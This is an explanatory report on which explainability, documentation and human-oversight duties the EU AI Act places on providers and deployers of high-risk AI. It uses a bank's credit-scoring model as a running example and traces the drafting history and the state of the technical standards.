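# Explainability requirements for high-risk AI in the EU AI Act and Australia's AI guardrails

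## Who must explain what, and which AI systems are covered

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets the most duties for those it classes as high-risk. Several of these duties concern explanation. People who use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, and some of the people it affects can ask why a decision went against them. In 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would define high risk by broad principles instead of a fixed list. It has not enacted them, but it published a voluntary version alongside the proposal.

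Suppose a bank rejects an application for a loan to renovate a kitchen. The bank bought its scoring model from a supplier. The model calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history. This applicant scored below the bank's cut-off, and a loan officer looked at the file and signed the rejection letter. Three people may now want different explanations.

An engineer at the supplier wants to know whether the model is sound in general, for example whether scores fall as debts rise or whether postcode has more influence than it should. The loan officer is handling one application and needs to know what the applicant's score means, how far to trust it and whether there are grounds to overrule it. The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused, and perhaps what would have got it approved.

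The Act calls the supplier the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The applicant is an affected person, because the bank uses the system to help make a decision about them. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 covers providers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based.

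A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this can happen under Article 25: putting one's own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants becomes a provider in the third way. The chatbot's original supplier must then help the bank. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A supplier does not have to provide this help if it had clearly specified that the system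 must not be changed into a high-risk one.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

People often use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about the Act. Transparency means making information about a system available. If the bank tells the applicant that software scored her file, and the supplier publishes the software's error rates, both have been transparent, but neither has told her why she did not get the loan. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what an output means and how it arises. It depends on the person as much as on the model. For example, a score of 540 is of little use to an officer who does not know the scale or how many borrowers with that score default. An explanation answers a question about the system or its output in a way that helps the intended audience understand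 it.

Explanations also differ in scope. The engineer wants a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole, while the applicant wants a local one, which covers a single output. Neither can replace the other. For example, income may be the most important factor across all applicants even if two missed phone bills were the deciding factor in this refusal.

The supplier of a credit model often cannot fully explain its decisions, because nobody writes the rule the model applies. Developers choose the type of model, the data and the measure of success. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the record of which past borrowers repaid. A common type of credit model adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. An engineer can print out every tree and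 recompute any score by hand, but still not find a recognisable reason for a refusal. A given level of debt may lower the score in one tree and raise it slightly in another for applicants of a certain age with two credit cards, and the refusal results from the sum of all these effects. Neural networks are even harder to explain because they have millions or billions of internal numbers.

Models trained on data vary in how hard they are to understand. Some are simple scorecards, in which each answer earns a fixed number of points, and a loan officer can read them at a glance. A model may also be opaque to the bank because the supplier keeps its workings secret. A contract or court order can require the supplier to disclose them, but disclosure does not make a complex model simpler.

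### The product route

The high-risk rules create duties to the applicant, the officer or the engineer only if the software is classified as a high-risk AI system. It must first be an AI system, which under Article 3 means that it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that refuses an applicant by applying a fixed rule written by the bank's staff would probably not qualify. An AI system can be classified as high-risk by two routes, and the Commission's draft guidelines give the fullest account of both.

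The European Commission should have issued its guidelines on high-risk AI by 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but it published a draft on 19 May. The law firm Arendt records that the consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports a promise to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but as of early December 2026 no final version seems to have appeared. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

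The first way an AI system can be high-risk is through product-safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars, aircraft and other goods. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product law also requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal has cited them. The European Commission treats this as a choice of procedure only, so a toy maker's high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if the toy maker skips the outside assessor.

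Much therefore depends on the term "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council narrowed in July 2026. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers health and safety or property. Under the amendment, however, it fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, but Article 6(1b) brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), a product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference, for example, no longer meets the second condition of the route.

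The amended definition of "safety component" probably doesn't exclude many systems. For example, software that tunes the flame in a household boiler to save gas has no safety function, because its purpose is efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. The European Commission gave essentially this example in May, under the old definition, and was already interpreting "safety function" the way the new text defines it. The amendment looks more like that interpretation written into law than a real narrowing of the category.

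The same regulation made a bigger change for machinery, moving it to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. A vision system that stops a factory robot when someone steps into its cell may well remain high-risk, but its maker's detailed duties will be in machinery law.

### The list in Annex III

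Our applicant's case falls under the second route, Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count, although the Commission can amend the list under conditions that the Act sets. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score.

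Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. On the European Commission's reading, human involvement such as the loan officer's signature does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for. A disclaimer also makes little difference. If a provider's terms of service forbid credit scoring but its advertising promotes it, the system is high-risk.

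Point 5(b) appears to cover a loan for a kitchen but might not cover one for a holiday, because the draft treats leisure and travel loans, premium credit cards and margin lending as non-essential services. A model intended for both kinds of loan is high-risk. The draft's distinction seems open to challenge, and a court could take a different view, because the wording of point 5(b) does not distinguish between kinds of credit. The limit comes from the heading of the area and from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles.

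Under the draft, the high-risk rules do not cover AI used for loans to companies, even where the bank checks the owner's own creditworthiness as backing. They also do not cover systems that only set prices, unless pricing and the credit assessment form one integrated process, or fraud detection, even if its output later feeds into a credit score. The draft also excludes assistants that tell applicants how particular answers may affect their chances of approval, and systems that handle complaints after a refusal, provided they take no part in the scoring. The software an applicant uses to understand a decision can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules that apply to the model behind it.

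### The Article 6(3) filter

A system on the Annex III list can still get out. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt it if any one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
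- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as pulling up the legal provisions that an official will need.

All the conditions require that the system not materially influence the outcome, and the European Commission wants them read narrowly. For example, software that files visa documents into fixed folders meets the conditions, but software that marks the same documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that judgement influences the official. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not avoid the problem, because under the draft the combination is assessed as a whole if its joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

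A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exception. As in EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring closely matches this definition, so a model that scores individual borrowers seems very unlikely to qualify for the exception. The same goes for most software that ranks job applicants.

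The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and no authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider must write up its assessment before the system goes on the market, including why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A bank buying software can check the database to see whether a supplier has claimed the exemption, but the assessment stays in the supplier's files until an authority asks for it. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules. Until an authority reclassifies the system, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, including those on interpretable output.

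### When the rules start to apply

None of those duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The new dates govern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers. The affected person's right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside that chapter, so the new dates do not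 determine when it starts to apply.

Systems already on the market are treated differently, and secondary accounts disagree about the cut-off, probably because Article 111(2) has changed. The original article exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly, and the European Commission's draft still gives that date. The amended article replaces this date with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Chapter III has no single date of application, since its section on assessment bodies has applied since August 2025. But recital 39 of the amending regulation refers to systems marketed before "the relevant provisions" apply, so the sensible reading is that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

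The exemption is generous because it attaches to the type and model of a system, not to each copy. A supplier who lawfully sells the first copy of a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling that model to other banks for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear how much change would end the exemption. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies only after "significant changes", while one sentence of recital 39 makes the exemption depend on a design that "remains unchanged". Neither addresses retraining on new data, which is probably the most common change to a credit model after launch.

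Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A separate rule in Article 111(1) covers AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, listed in Annex X. Components in place before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030.

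## What EU providers must build in and write down

Article 13 of the Act contains most of the supplier's duties on explanation. Its first paragraph covers the design of the system, the second requires instructions for use, and the third lists what the instructions must contain. Article 11 also requires a technical file, and Article 12 requires a logging function. The instructions go to the bank and the technical file is for the authorities, but the applicant receives neither. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Article 13, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* shows.

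### What "sufficiently transparent" means

Article 13(1) requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that its workings are "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret" its output and use it appropriately. The duty covers the product as well as its paperwork. Suppose the supplier's software returned only "approve" or "decline". The loan officer could learn from a thorough manual how often the software is right on average, but could not tell a narrow refusal from a clear one unless the supplier changed the software.

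The article's next sentence partly clarifies the word "sufficiently". Providers must ensure an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", with a view to both the provider and the deployer meeting their duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. Section 3 requires the bank, among other things, to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. So a system is probably transparent enough if the bank can do these things.

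A refused applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, so giving reasons to the applicant is not one of the Section 3 duties. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024) treats the interpretable output required by Article 13(1) as the basis for explanations under Article 86. A well-run bank might use the output that way, but Article 13 does not oblige the supplier to design for it. A bank that wants reasons it can pass on to applicants should ask for them in the purchase contract.

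The article leaves most of the engineering details open. The "type" of transparency could be a number, a chart, a written sentence or a day's training for loan officers. The "degree" could be anything from a rough confidence level to a full breakdown of the score. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so what is required can differ between a lift and a credit model, and can change over time. If a reliable method of explaining scores became normal in the credit industry, a provider that left it out would find it harder to argue that its product was sufficiently transparent.

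### What the instructions must tell the bank

Under Article 13(2), the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. It is hard to be both concise and complete, and the right balance depends on the reader. Under Recital 72, which explains the article, providers should consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the deployers they are selling to. A large bank's model validation team can use a statistical appendix, but a small lender may have only loan officers to read the instructions.

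The article refers to deployers, which are mostly organisations. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, infers from its references to interpretation that the instructions must also help the people who use the system on the organisation's behalf. If that is right, instructions that only the bank's data scientists can follow are inadequate, unless the data scientists explain them to the loan officers.

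Article 13(3) sets the minimum contents. Four items bear directly on explanation:

| Item | What the instructions must cover | Qualifier | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(iv) | The system's technical capabilities and characteristics for providing information that helps explain its output | "where applicable" | Whether the software can list the factors that lowered a score, and how it calculates them |
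| (b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" | The scale of the score and the default rate at each level |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | none | A screen that shows how far the applicant is from the cut-off |
| (f) | Mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting logs | "where relevant" | How to retrieve the data and model version behind an old score |

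Item (b)(iv) requires the supplier to describe any explanation function the software has, but does not require the supplier to build one. "Where applicable" cannot have quite the same effect in (b)(vii), because Article 13(1) already requires every high-risk system to be open to interpretation. There, the phrase more plausibly exempts systems whose output nobody has to interpret, such as a safety system that stops a lift. Somebody always has to interpret a credit score, so the supplier of our model must provide the information in (b)(vii).

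Item (d) has no qualifier. It refers to the technical measures "put in place" to facilitate interpretation, which implies that the provider has put some in place. A provider with none would have to argue that the score is interpretable on its own.

Other items in the instructions help users interpret the output indirectly. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. A loan officer who knows the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories can give those applicants' scores less weight, even without knowing how the model produced them.

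The Act lists types of information but not how much detail each requires. Schnurr suggests building on model cards, short standardised documents that describe a model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. He thinks a complete model card can cover most of the items in (b), but that it covers (b)(vii), on interpreting the output, only "possibly to some degree". He also suggests that suppliers describe the system around the model. In lending, for example, a bank's software may use a fixed rule to refuse an applicant who was recently bankrupt before the model runs. A description of the model alone would then give the wrong reason for the refusal.

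Providers can also summarise the information they give deployers. Schnurr points out that aggregated information is easier to read and protects trade secrets, provided it keeps enough detail for the deployer to draw meaningful conclusions. Nannini, however, finds no measure in the Act of whether an explanation is relevant, complete or useful for taking action, and he expects some providers to offer token transparency while withholding commercially valuable information. If that happens, a bank could cite little in the Act beyond the general wording of Article 13(2).

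### The technical file

The technical file has to show the authorities, and any outside assessor, that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 11, the provider must draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists its contents, and several of them concern how the model reaches its outputs:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with the reasoning and assumptions behind them
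- what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters
- any trade-offs the provider made in order to meet the high-risk requirements
- an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to help them interpret outputs

The file should therefore contain the supplier's reasons for choosing a model that is hard to explain. If the supplier rejected a simple scorecard in favour of several hundred decision trees because the trees predicted defaults slightly better, Annex IV appears to require a record of that trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An authority could then ask whether the gain in accuracy justified using a model that is harder to explain.

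For models of this kind, the sensible reading of "relevance of the different parameters" is that the supplier should describe the main inputs and design settings and how much each matters. Engineers normally use "parameters" to mean a model's internal numbers, but a list of thousands of those would not be useful.

The bank has no right to the file under Article 11. Schnurr notes that the instructions for use repeat selected parts of the file in condensed form, and he takes this as a sign that legislators wanted deployers to have less detail than authorities. Smaller companies may give the information required for the file in simplified form.

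### The logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For a credit model, it does not explicitly require the log to include the applicant's data or even the score.

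A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, adds some detail. The sample in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for a provider or an authority to check whether it was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and whether it stayed within its intended purpose. Such a log might show that the approved version of the model scored the kitchen loan on 3 March, but it would not show why the score was 540.

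Explanation still requires logs, because nobody can explain an old score without the data and the model version that produced it. Under the same draft, how strict logging must be depends on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The Act itself generally requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. A supplier could satisfy the draft's definition of traceability without storing every input, so a bank that expects complaints from refused applicants should check what its system records.

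### Does the model itself have to be explainable?

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much Article 13(1) requires. Under a strict reading, a model whose outputs nobody can explain does not comply, however good its documentation. Under a looser reading, good documentation of the system's performance and limits is generally enough.

Panigutti, Hamon, Hupont and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, describe a camp that expects transparent models will have to replace opaque ones. Nannini comes close to this position, writing that the Act legally requires "embedded explainability capacities by design" in high-risk systems, but he also finds no clear technical standard for a sufficient explanation. According to Nannini, Selbst and Powles made a similar argument about EU data protection law in 2017, when they suggested that companies could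 not lawfully deploy a system if the required explanation was infeasible.

Panigutti and colleagues conclude that the Act does not mandate explainable-AI techniques, but relies on transparency, documentation and human oversight to achieve its aims. Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion. He distinguishes broad interpretability, or understanding how a system works in general, from narrow interpretability, or understanding why it produced a particular output. In his view, general information about the system can normally satisfy Article 13, and providers need methods that explain particular outputs only where nothing else can mitigate the risk.

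Schnurr wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. The members that gave the project support or input included Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com, Mozilla and two public regulators. Companies that sell opaque models would benefit from the modest reading, which is a reason to check the argument against the text.

#### The wording and the recital

The article requires every high-risk system to allow deployers to "interpret" its output, but the instructions need to cover the system's ability to help "explain" its output only "where applicable". It is hard to see why the drafters would have added that qualifier if the law required every model to be explainable. This supports the modest reading, but not conclusively. The same qualifier appears in (b)(vii), where it cannot make interpretation optional, so the drafters evidently did not use it with much care.

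"Interpret" is ambiguous. It can mean understanding what a score indicates, which a loan officer does if they know that about one in eight borrowers with a score of 540 default. It can also include knowing how the score came about, in which case the officer needs to know about the two missed phone bills. The demanding reading relies on this second sense, which Article 13 doesn't clearly require.

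Recital 72 mostly concerns the system as a whole. It calls for systems designed so that deployers can understand how they work, evaluate their functionality and comprehend their strengths and limitations. It mentions individual outputs when it lists the contents of the instructions, which include measures to help interpret those outputs. The recital still counts against treating a table of accuracy figures as enough, since a deployer can know a system's error rate without knowing how it works.

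The structure of the Act also counts against the demanding reading. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and opaque models are not among them. The European Commission says on its page about the Act that it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and lists credit scoring and CV sorting there among the high-risk uses that the Act regulates. Under the demanding reading, Article 13 would ban many of the systems that the rest of the chapter regulates. If legislators had intended such a ban, they would probably have stated it more plainly than with the words "sufficiently transparent".

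#### The drafting history

The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the main sentence of Article 13(1), but with "users" instead of "deployers". In late 2022 the Council, which represents the national governments, removed the word "interpret" and asked only that users be able to understand the system and use it appropriately.

In June 2023, the European Parliament took the opposite approach, proposing that transparency should mean that providers use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. It also wanted users to be able to explain decisions to the people affected.

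The final text returned to the Commission's sentence. It dropped the Parliament's definition and the link to affected people. The Parliament's proposal that the instructions should state how far a system can explain its decisions survived in weaker form as (b)(iv). The legislators therefore had a text close to the demanding reading before them and did not adopt it. They did not adopt the Council's weaker version either, which suggests that "interpret" is meant to add something to "understand". The Court of Justice starts from a law's wording, context and purpose, and would treat this history as supporting evidence at most.

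Panigutti and colleagues analysed the 2021 proposal, which contained neither (b)(iv) nor (b)(vii), so their conclusion does not automatically hold for the final Act. Schnurr worked from the final text, and his agreement with them is better evidence about the final Act than their original analysis.

#### An exam, a loan and a job application

Panigutti and colleagues tested their view on software that monitors students during online exams. According to Nannini, they showed how documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures could meet the transparency and oversight requirements without explanation techniques or a model that is transparent by design.

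The exam software example suits the modest reading because a supervisor can usually watch the recording and judge whether a flagged student was cheating, so an explanation of the alert adds little. A loan officer has no equivalent of the recording, since an applicant's score is a prediction about the next several years. The officer cannot check the score by looking at the applicant's file, because the model has already used that file.

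Performance documentation is even weaker in hiring. Schnurr himself argues that nobody has a clear benchmark for whether a candidate was the right choice, so it is unclear what an accuracy figure for CV-ranking software measures. A deployer who can neither verify the ranking nor rely on the accuracy figure needs another way to judge the ranking, and an explanation of what drove it is an obvious option.

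A weak step in Schnurr's argument is his claim that general information about a system can help people infer why it produced a specific output. This is true of a simple scorecard, but with a model of several hundred decision trees, the officer cannot tell what decided this application from the training data, the error rates and the most important inputs overall. The modest reading does not need this claim if "interpret" means only knowing what an output means, but under that narrower meaning it cannot also be credited with explaining individual outputs.

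Article 13 probably does not outlaw opaque models, as the modest reading holds, but general performance figures do not always satisfy it. The supplier of a credit model should at least tell the bank what the scale means, how many borrowers default at each level, how uncertain a given score is, which inputs generally raise or lower it, and which applicants differ too much from the training data for the score to be reliable. Schnurr recommends measures of uncertainty as a possible alternative where interpretability is hard. Whether the officer also needs reasons for each score depends on what Article 14 requires of human oversight.

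### How the wording becomes something to test

Engineers can't test a system against a phrase as vague as "sufficiently transparent". The AI Act deals with such phrases the way EU product law usually does, through technical standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, a committee of experts drafts it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

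Under Article 40, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply. An authority can still find that a system falls short, but it has to show why. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who does not use them has to describe its own solutions in the technical file.

The Commission made its first formal request for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, to CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out what the ten requested deliverables should contain. The transparency standard should define all the information Article 13 calls for, including information that helps deployers understand outputs. It should also set the scope and structure of the documents and the criteria providers must meet when they write them. The result should be "comprehensive,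 meaningful, accessible and understandable" for its audience.

These demands apply to documents. An assessor could check whether the instructions contain a section on interpreting outputs and whether the supplier wrote it for loan officers, but the documents alone would not show whether a loan officer understands the score. The JRC does ask for requirements precise enough to verify, and says that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

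The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A standard on what instructions must contain could cover Article 13(2) and (3) without settling whether the system's design satisfies 13(1). The logging draft ends with an Annex ZA that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. If the transparency standard has the same annex, providers should check there whether it covers the design duty in 13(1).

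#### Who checks

For most uses on the Annex III list, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 43, it examines its own technical file and quality management and declares that the system complies, without needing outside approval before the first sale. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers need an outside assessor (a notified body) unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they can choose self-assessment. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law.

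The supplier of our credit model is therefore the first judge of whether its software is transparent enough. A market surveillance authority can disagree later, and fines for providers who breach their obligations can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. But an authority has to investigate first, and missing explanations cause few visible accidents, so in practice a bank's purchasing department may put more pressure on the supplier than a regulator does.

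### Where the standards stand

prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft) is the most important standard for Article 13. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. Because it will contain requirements, the standard could support a presumption of conformity.

The committee has reorganised this work more than once. A project entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), groups logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) grouped transparency and human oversight in Part 3. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts, all still under development. These changes have left a mismatch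 on the German project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), where Part 2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness" but its description is entirely about transparency.

The transparency draft now seems to be the slowest of the three. On 28 May 2026, the logging draft entered its enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. DIN dates its edition of the human oversight draft to September 2026 and its edition of the transparency draft to January 2027.

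If the enquiry on the transparency standard opens around then, the standard may not be published before the high-risk duties start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. iTeh Standards gives the end of May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, about a year after its enquiry began. A similar interval would put the transparency standard in early 2028, and the Commission would then still have to review it and cite it in the Official Journal.

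The standards bodies may move faster than that. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up their work on AI standards, partly by allowing a standard to be published after a successful enquiry without a second vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. If no suitable standard is ready, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which also create a presumption of conformity.

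Outsiders can see little of how the committees make these choices. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint about the European Commission's role in the process. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness. The committees' decisions about what counts as adequate transparency may have more practical effect than Article 13 itself.

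#### The international standards

One of the two international documents already available, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, is a taxonomy of transparency information. It defines what different audiences might need to know about an AI system, so that a supplier and a bank, for example, can mean the same thing by "intended use". The European standards bodies put it to a formal vote in July and August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025). The JRC had seen it as a possible basis for the European standard, provided it covered everything the Act requires, including risks to individuals. The European standard would then add the requirements themselves.

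ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 deals directly with explainability. It describes the aims different people may have in seeking an explanation, and approaches and methods that can serve those aims. A provider could use it to choose one method for loan officers and another for its own engineers. It would not support a presumption of conformity under the JRC's criterion, because it offers guidance on methods without prescribing one.

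Neither international document sets a measurable threshold for explanations, such as how accurate they must be or how many users must understand them. A taxonomy can establish that a supplier should give some guidance on interpreting outputs, and a catalogue of methods can show how to do it. prEN 18229-2 may still set such a threshold, although its published scope does not mention one.

A general threshold would be surprising, since Schnurr finds one so hard to define. Interpretability depends on the audience's skills and goals, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. The committee could still require suppliers to test their instructions, for example by having loan officers interpret sample scores and recording how many they get right. A supplier can already run such a test and put the results in its technical file. The results would probably persuade an authority more than a long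 description of the model would.

### Official guidance

Until a standard arrives, official guidance could narrow the gap. The Commission plans to develop several sets of guidelines during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The first set covers which systems count as high-risk and is the draft that IAPP reported in May 2026. The Commission has also consulted on draft guidance about reporting serious incidents, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

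Another set of guidelines on the list covers the "transparency requirements" of Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. It does not explain how a provider can make a credit score interpretable. The promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements would do that, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published practical guides to the high-risk requirements, including one on transparency. The guides grew out of the country's regulatory sandbox, in which companies work on compliance under an authority's supervision. Providers can use them to organise their work on Article 13 until the European documents are ready. The guides are not binding, and following them gives a provider no presumption of conformity, even in Spain.

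## What the human overseer must be able to understand

Article 13 leaves open whether the loan officer needs reasons for each score. That depends on Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In lending, discrimination is an obvious risk, and the officer is supposed to be a safeguard against it.

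*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the role of explanation in human oversight to the Commission's 2018 strategy on AI, which held that people should be able to retrace the steps behind a system's decisions. An expert group set up by the Commission later treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so that intensive testing could make up for weak human supervision. Article 14(3) keeps some of that flexibility. It requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and it lets the supplier build them into the software, specify them for the bank to carry out, or do both.

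### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The system must reach the bank in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | The overseer must be able to | What this takes for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates, known weak spots, training, and figures on how scores and refusals change over time |
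| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Training, ideally including practice with wrong scores |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, taking account of the tools available | The scale and the default rate at each score, and possibly the reasons for a score |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override function, the authority to use it, and grounds for thinking a score is wrong |
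| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A stop function and a manual process to fall back on |

Points (a), (b) and (e) do not require an explanation of any single output. For example, a risk analyst who sees refusals double in a week has detected an anomaly, even without knowing why any particular applicant was refused.

The Act calls the tendency in point (b) automation bias. An officer may be showing it if they would have approved the kitchen loan on the file alone but sign the refusal after seeing a score of 540. Experts can show it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Point (b) requires only that overseers can stay aware of the tendency, and awareness does not always prevent it.

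Point (c) comes closest to requiring reasons for each score. But it mentions interpretation tools only as an example and only where they are "available", so it does not clearly oblige the supplier to build any. As under Article 13, it may be enough for the overseer to know what risk of default a score indicates.

Point (d) is a stronger reason for requiring individual explanations. An officer can override a score without one, but needs grounds for doing so. Some grounds come from outside the model, such as the applicant having started a better-paid job last week. Others are apparent only with an explanation. If two missed phone bills decided the score, a letter from the phone company admitting that it billed the applicant wrongly matters a great deal, but an officer who sees only the score can't tell that the bills decided it.

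Article 14 arguably requires reasons for individual scores when officers have no other way to spot a wrong score, because they could not otherwise oversee the system "effectively". But this argument assumes that explanations help people spot wrong outputs. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, with mostly disappointing results.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

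### What the bank has to do

Article 14 requires the supplier to make oversight possible, but whether oversight works also depends on the bank. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who needs a manager's signature for every override probably lacks the authority, and one who has four minutes per file may lack the support.

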